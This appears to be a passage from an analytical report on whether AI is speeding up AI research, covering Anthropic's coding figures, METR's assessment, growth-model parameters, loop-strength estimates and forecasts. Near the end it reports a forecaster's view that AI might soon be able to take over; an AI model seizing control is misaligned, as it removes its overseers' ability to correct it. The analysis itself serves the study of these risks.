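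An agent that can't tell a good result from a poor one would not do much better if it had to spend its whole budget. Jang's agents showed a similar weakness when they rebuilt a Go program. More chips would not help such an agent much, since it already fails to use the ones it has.

### Eight times the code

At a company, people can supply the judgement that the agents lack. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in, and rose faster in 2026, once Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter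 of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Eight times the code would mean eight times the research only if researchers did nothing but write code, and if every new line were as useful as the old ones. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure does imply. His simplest formula is

$$U = M^{s}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code, $s$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and $U$ is the increase in a researcher's total output. With $M$ = 8 and $s$ = 0.5, $U$ is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The formula assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the answer would be 3.22.

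One might expect the result to depend on how easily coding can replace other research work, such as thinking and discussion. It hardly does. Suppose the two replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Researchers would then have cut their coding to about 17% of their time, and AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce so much code. The time this freed would raise their total output to 2.75 times its old level. If the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 3, researchers would now spend 95% of their time coding, only 4.2 times as fast as before, and total output would be 3.07 times the old level. (This elasticity concerns two parts of a researcher's job. The one in the growth models concerns researchers and computers.)

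Kwa also argues that the other work cannot be a strict bottleneck. If each piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and of other work, no speed-up in coding could have more than doubled the amount of code worth writing.

The main weakness of this estimate is that the extra code may not be worth writing. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and Kwa's estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 when he allowed for this. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 would reduce it to 4.4-fold and lower a researcher's gain to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the increase, because output per person rose from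 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

AI also writes code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR, for example, now have AI build diagrams of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Such code may be slightly useful, but it adds little to research. Another METR researcher, Nate Rush, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. By Kwa's formula, that makes a researcher about 1.6 times as productive.

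Even this does not measure the speed of AI progress, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The last column of the table applies this rule with compute held fixed.

| Assumption about the code | Output per researcher | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| All of the eightfold increase is as useful as before | 2.83 times | 1.8 times |
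| Kwa's best guess | about 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long and helps most with low-stakes work | 1.84 to 2.08 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Rush's suggestion | about 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

So eight times as much code could easily mean less than twice as much progress. The exponents are guesses, and the rule sets no limit on the gains. If labour replaces experimental compute less easily than the rule assumes, the gains would be smaller and would eventually stop. But compute has not stayed fixed. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by the same rule would make research 1.6 times as fast each year without help from AI.

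Staff report much higher figures. In an Anthropic survey from March 2026, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI. According to The Indian Express, by the autumn people using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research labour had grown 12-fold, progress under Greenblatt's rule would be almost four times as fast, about double what METR found. Either staff overestimate their gains, or something other than labour limits progress more than the rule assumes.

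Workers may well overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are. Even an accurate estimate of speed can mislead, because a researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a week only if they would have built it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked.

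An outside estimate made before the Mythos announcement was much lower than the staff's. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", which fits the result of the shadow evaluations.

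### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct method is to measure how fast the models improve and then estimate how much of any change comes from AI. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

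METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version of this index, which includes models it has not released. METR found that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing the rest of the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

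Three newer, unreleased internal models make it hard to maintain that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be interpreted that way.

Ord still thinks the jump matters. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, after allowing for this gain, Ord finds progress only 1.4 times as fast. On Ord's reading, computation accounts for more of the speed-up. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after testing it with public data.

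METR also got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's models scored too low in the earlier period, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and weaken METR's conclusion. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would not affect the conclusion.

AI's share of the speed-up is even harder to measure. METR guessed about 80%, but called the guess substantially uncertain. It had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part at first. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Kwa's best guess implies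 the same figure, but the match is weaker support than it seems because both numbers depend on informal guesses by people at METR.

One researcher METR interviewed said Anthropic had found very promising directions simply because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Research labour had been the limit in this case. Claude did not need better judgement than the staff, because the experiments showed which ideas worked. But each idea needs its own experiment, so research done this way uses more compute as it speeds up.

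METR's finding of no serious bottleneck in the coming year would be the most useful evidence on whether compute or data will become the limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals lack ideas or know-how as well as chips.

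The index could overstate or understate the acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists METR's reasons. The true acceleration could be smaller because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, Rodriguez notes that scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

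Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one year as a warning threshold. Its August risk report gave a smaller speed-up, but METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in its share-offering documents that it has crossed the threshold.

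### Whether friction stops the gains from compounding

Gains from using AI in research compound only if the faster research produces models that speed it up again. A doubling of pace does not show that this is happening, because AI might speed up research only once, as a better programming language might.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models, expects friction to prevent this. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), written soon after Karpathy released his agent, Lambert accepted that AI would become central to developing AI and that 2026 would bring a big step. But he expected progress to look, in hindsight, closer to a straight line than an exponential, because each part of the self-improvement loop loses some of the gain.

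One loss Lambert describes is that AI automates research that is too narrow. An agent can improve a single test score, but that doesn't always make the model better to use. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he thinks takes intuition more than optimisation, so this part of his argument implies that judgement is the limit. He also recalls that AutoML, software that was supposed to design networks automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

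He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so a data centre running 10,000 of them would repeat a lot of work. In the growth equation, duplicated work lowers λ, and with it the returns to research. If β is 0.5 and duplication lowers λ from 0.75 to 0.4, *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.8, and progress with a fixed amount of computing hardware slows down instead of speeding up. The limits in this case are the supply of distinct ideas and the time to run experiments on them.

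The remaining friction Lambert describes is that people decide which projects get chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to an AI working alone. He does not consider this a large obstacle, and it depends as much on whether people trust the AI as on the supply of chips.

The case against him is that much of this friction comes from the limits of today's models. People have to think of tasks for thirty agents because the agents are bad at choosing their own. If a later model chooses well, it can direct the others, and human supervision no longer limits how fast the work goes. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing at the beginning of 2026 to about a quarter by August. METR found signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

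Like the data shortages that Forethought considered, friction can stop an acceleration only if it grows. It might grow because, according to Lambert, leading models keep getting more complicated to build. He quotes Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. But AI may get better at handling complexity faster than the complexity increases.

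Similar agents producing similar ideas looks like a more lasting problem, because making a model smarter does not make its copies differ. A lab could reduce the repetition by training several different models, though this takes more chips, or by giving each agent different papers to read and different past experiments to build on.

METR's assessment, which came months after Lambert's essay, weakens his case without refuting it. METR found no sign of strongly diminishing returns. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and after reading the assessment he said he had been seriously wrong. But Lambert had also predicted a big step that year, so a single doubling fits his view as well as the opposing one. On Lambert's account, the pace should settle near its new level once labs have automated the easy work, whereas a compounding loop should push it well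 past twice the old rate, and further still when the next models join the research.

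## Estimates from the record of AI labs

Whether one doubling of pace leads to the next depends largely on two numbers from the growth models: how easily research labour can replace experimental compute (σ), and how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles (*r*). Nobody has measured either directly, but economists have tried to infer both from what AI labs bought and how fast their software improved.

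### What labs bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method depends on how a business responds to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use more computing per researcher. It will use a lot more if computing can easily take the place of people, and hardly any more if each researcher needs a fixed amount. The equation is

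$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research computing, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the average wage and $p$ is the price of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab with a σ of 0.5 will use about three times as much per researcher, and a lab with a σ of 2 will use a hundred times as much.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. On this estimate, labour replaces compute so easily that a fixed supply of chips would put no upper limit on research.

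But the labs' models also grew much larger over those years, and an experiment may have to be nearly as big as the latest model to be informative. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research computing with the number of full-size experiments it could run. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

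The same purchases can support both answers because computing got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, salaries stay the same, and a lab responds by using 380 times as much computing per researcher, as a σ of 2.58 predicts. If its largest model also takes 380 times as much computing to train, a full-size experiment costs 38 times as much as before, yet the lab runs just as many per researcher, as a σ of zero predicts.

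Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding model size to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. This is a good reason to doubt the first version. For the second version, they had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every lab and year (a third of one, unless small experiments can stand in for large ones), so the second estimate of σ comes entirely from changes in headcount. They warn that it "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

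The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. That implies that everything else took about nine times as much computing as final training runs, not a third as much. They also cite a similar split for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. The two figures for the ratio may be based on different definitions of "training", since a lab can count a large experiment as training in its accounts. Errors in the ratio would affect σ only if they changed over time.

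OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been below 1% at the start, so Whitfill and Wu could reasonably ignore AI labour in their data, which end in 2024. A similar study using 2026 data will have to count it.

The other data are patchy too. The headcounts include people who do no research. DeepMind's accounts show its wage bill for most of the period, but OpenAI's show it only for its early years as a nonprofit. Most of the remaining wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each lab used. The method also assumes that labs could buy as much as they liked at the going price, which seems unlikely because they were all competing for the same chips and the same few researchers.

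They repeated both calculations with different data and assumptions.

| Data or assumption | σ, counting computing | σ, counting full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results in the last row as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is below 1 and therefore implies a ceiling, whereas the other estimates are above 1. The new calculation accounts for better software, which lets a chip do more useful research. This makes useful computing cheaper than rental prices suggest, so labs appear to have responded less strongly to the fall in price. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could still be slightly above 1. If it is 0.89, and labour and compute have equal weights,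 unlimited labour could make research about 330 times as fast, and the ceiling would hardly matter for a long time.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the data rule out very little until someone establishes how large an experiment has to be.

### Software gains and research effort

The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple in a year, *r* is 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, so feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6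 for *r*, with a central value of 1.2.

Cunningham and colleagues get almost the same answer using round numbers. Staff at the leading labs and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown about threefold a year, and so has software efficiency, according to one widely used estimate. These rates give an *r* of 1, which is the threshold.

Even an *r* somewhat above 1 may not be enough. The historical figure reflects labs adding researchers and chips together, whereas a loop on fixed computers adds only AI researchers. According to Whitfill and Wu, in the middle case, where σ is 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. If the share is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule, *r* has to be above 1.8. The required *r* falls back towards 1 if better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, which again depends on whether the experiments have to keep growing.

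The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas drew a more sceptical conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last and ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, since progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

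All these estimates of *r* depend on how fast software efficiency has grown, and published figures range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold growth in 2026 for the whole process of making a model, including the later stages of training, while the threefold figure covers only the first stage. The rest is about whether a better method helps small and large models equally.

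### Which improvements depend on scale

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular improvements. They removed important improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together these improvements explained less than a tenfold gain. Others from the literature might explain another factor of ten at most, which left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

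They found much of it by repeating the comparison at several model sizes. Transformers beat LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time, by a margin that grew with training compute. Most of the other inventions they tested helped about equally at every size. Extrapolating to the largest models, they could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

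Suppose a new design needs a fifth as much computation as the old one in a small training run, and its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times bigger. In a run a million times bigger, the old design would need 320 times as much computation as the new one. The advantage would have grown because the lab bought more chips, without anyone improving the new design, but the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress would count that growth as better software.

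According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort triples every year, *r* is about 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones. A self-improvement loop running on a fixed set of computers would not get the gains that past research got from making models bigger.

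The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for such a loop, because a lab that stopped buying chips today could still do enormous training runs. It could keep finding methods that work well at that scale, even if their advantage no longer grew. But the history of the transformer suggests that a few inventions whose value depended on scale produced most of the measured progress, so a steady average growth rate may be a poor guide to what thousands of AI researchers would find.

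### How much credit belongs to data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge went further in 2025, arguing that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert also calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress.

If they are right, the historical record overstates *r*, because economists' measures of research effort leave out most of what labs spend on data. Suppose software efficiency, staff and chips all tripled each year, but total research effort, including data, grew fivefold. Then *r* would be 0.68 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public estimates of labs' spending on data, so nobody outside the labs can make the correction.

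Data may also be hard to keep improving in a loop without new computers, because a lab gets most of the benefit of filtering its text only once, and making new training exercises with AI takes chips away from experiments. But AI might do this work well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training exercises than labs have now. Ho and colleagues also argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less. Cunningham and colleagues cite both that analysis and Millidge's without choosing between them.

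### How strong the loop is now

An estimate of *r* is not enough to determine whether today's AI is good enough to keep the loop going, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by two more numbers. These measure how much a given improvement in AI models raises research effort and how much better models become when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more staff or chips.

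They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public counterpart of the index that METR used at Anthropic. From past models, they estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points each time algorithms or training compute improve by a factor of *e* (about 2.72). By that estimate, when *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself if each extra point adds at least 15% to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's record. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Research effort also rises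 less than staff productivity, because part of that effort is compute.

Ramez Naam, who made the argument from chemistry in 2014, gave a much lower estimate in September 2026. He calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining.

The formula that Cunningham and colleagues use can give a figure that low or one above the threshold, depending on which inputs are chosen from the literature. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with the fourfold gain at Anthropic. The table combines these gains with the different estimates of software progress, assuming that research effort triples each year.

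| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* | Loop strength if staff are 4 times as productive | 2 times | 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Most of the values in the table are well below 1, which supports Naam's conclusion that the loop did not sustain itself over this period. The table gives less support to any particular estimate of how far the loop fell short. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

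Naam also relied on OpenAI's records of its models' performance on real research tasks. The models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that threshold had hardly changed by July. Extrapolating from benchmarks would put the threshold at about four hours for one of OpenAI's models of that period, 16 times as long. Naam noted that, similarly, in Anthropic's figures AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely alone.

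This is strong evidence that AI could not yet run a lab. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop, because AI can greatly speed up research even when people correct it every 15 minutes. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from staff using AI as an assistant. Naam had also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but METR reported such a sign about two months later.

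Another objection is that an average over the past year and a half is a poor guide to the strength of the loop today. Cunningham and colleagues think the return to better models has been rising. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which the models of 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model that autumn reported being twice as productive as with Mythos 5. If they were right, and labour counts for 0.55 of research effort, the loop would have passed the threshold provided the new model scored less than about 2.5 points higher. But according to Infobae, METR regarded such reports as very weak evidence because staff answered informal polls with little effort.

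Patel objects that AI research resembles mathematics in having results that can be checked. He argues that wherever AI could practise on checkable problems, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He also expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, since it works ten times as fast and never stops. But it would still have to wait for its training runs, so his argument depends on σ as much as Naam's depends on *r*.

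Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics of METR's finding, who pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it is still unclear how much of the effect came from extra computing for experiments and for running AI researchers, which a self-improvement loop on a fixed set of computers would not have.

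### What researchers and forecasters expect

People who work at AI labs generally say that more chips would help them a lot. A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team guessed that ten times as much computing would make the programme about five times as fast, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. If the same rule worked in reverse, a tenth of the computing would make it a fifth as fast. Greenblatt's rule implies that ten times the computing would give a speed-up of only 2.8 times.

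*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the extreme position, partly for simplicity, that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In that model, halving the growth rate of experimental compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress, and the number of AI researchers makes no difference.

The AI researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to become a bottleneck, but believed that abundant AI labour could get much more out of the same chips. It could design experiments better, run them at smaller scales, or work on improvements that need no large training run, such as the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The researchers guessed that progress would speed up 2-fold to 20-fold. If these were the largest speed-ups that unlimited labour could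 produce, and labour and computation had equal weights, the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) would be between 0.5 and 0.81. The true limits may be higher, since the interviewers asked about abundant labour rather than an unlimited amount.

Forecasts of an explosion are hard to compare because they refer to different events. In 2023 Davidson estimated a chance of about 65% that software progress alone would keep accelerating, at least for a while. In 2025 he and Houlden estimated a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. The 2025 estimates assume that AI has already taken over the research, so they are not forecasts for a particular date.

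In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that in a separate 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. They agreed only that this was possible, though 20 of them also rated it a severe and urgent risk.

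Forecasts have become bolder since then. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* says such a system would probably face speed limits, at least at first, so Clark's figure is not the chance of an explosion. In November, after METR's assessment, Mowshowitz put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought very rapid progress was close and that AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months.

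These forecasts show that well-informed people take the possibility seriously, but the forecasts are poor evidence about σ or *r* because the forecasters mostly know the same benchmark scores and the same heavily redacted report.

### Experiments to measure σ

A lab could measure σ much better than outsiders can. In 2025 Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to settle the debate, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving a lab's teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then comparing how much progress they make. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the historical data, in which all the inputs grew at once. The lab could save money by varying the number of AI agents instead of the number of people.

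The least expensive proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights, twice the researchers would make research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. Ten times the researchers would make research 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as fast. Those figures are easier to tell apart, but few managers have any experience of such a change.

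Cunningham and colleagues also ask labs to publish how much their improvements help at several model sizes. This would show how far small experiments can replace large ones, and therefore which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is more accurate. Labs could also publish how much computing they use for experiments and for running AI researchers, since they already have these figures.

No lab has published a randomised trial of this kind. The nearest result comes from METR, which in July 2026 compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in Keller Jordan's contest to train a small language model quickly. METR estimated from interviews with contestants that people's labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An agent found its first improvements for much less, including the cost of running it and its experiments. But its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars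 had been spent, while people kept finding improvements.

METR based the agent's results on a single run and varied the total budget rather than the balance between labour and compute, so the experiment does not give a value for σ. It does help to show that the agent stopped because it had run out of good ideas to test. A training run in this contest costs about a dollar, so the agent could have afforded many more experiments.
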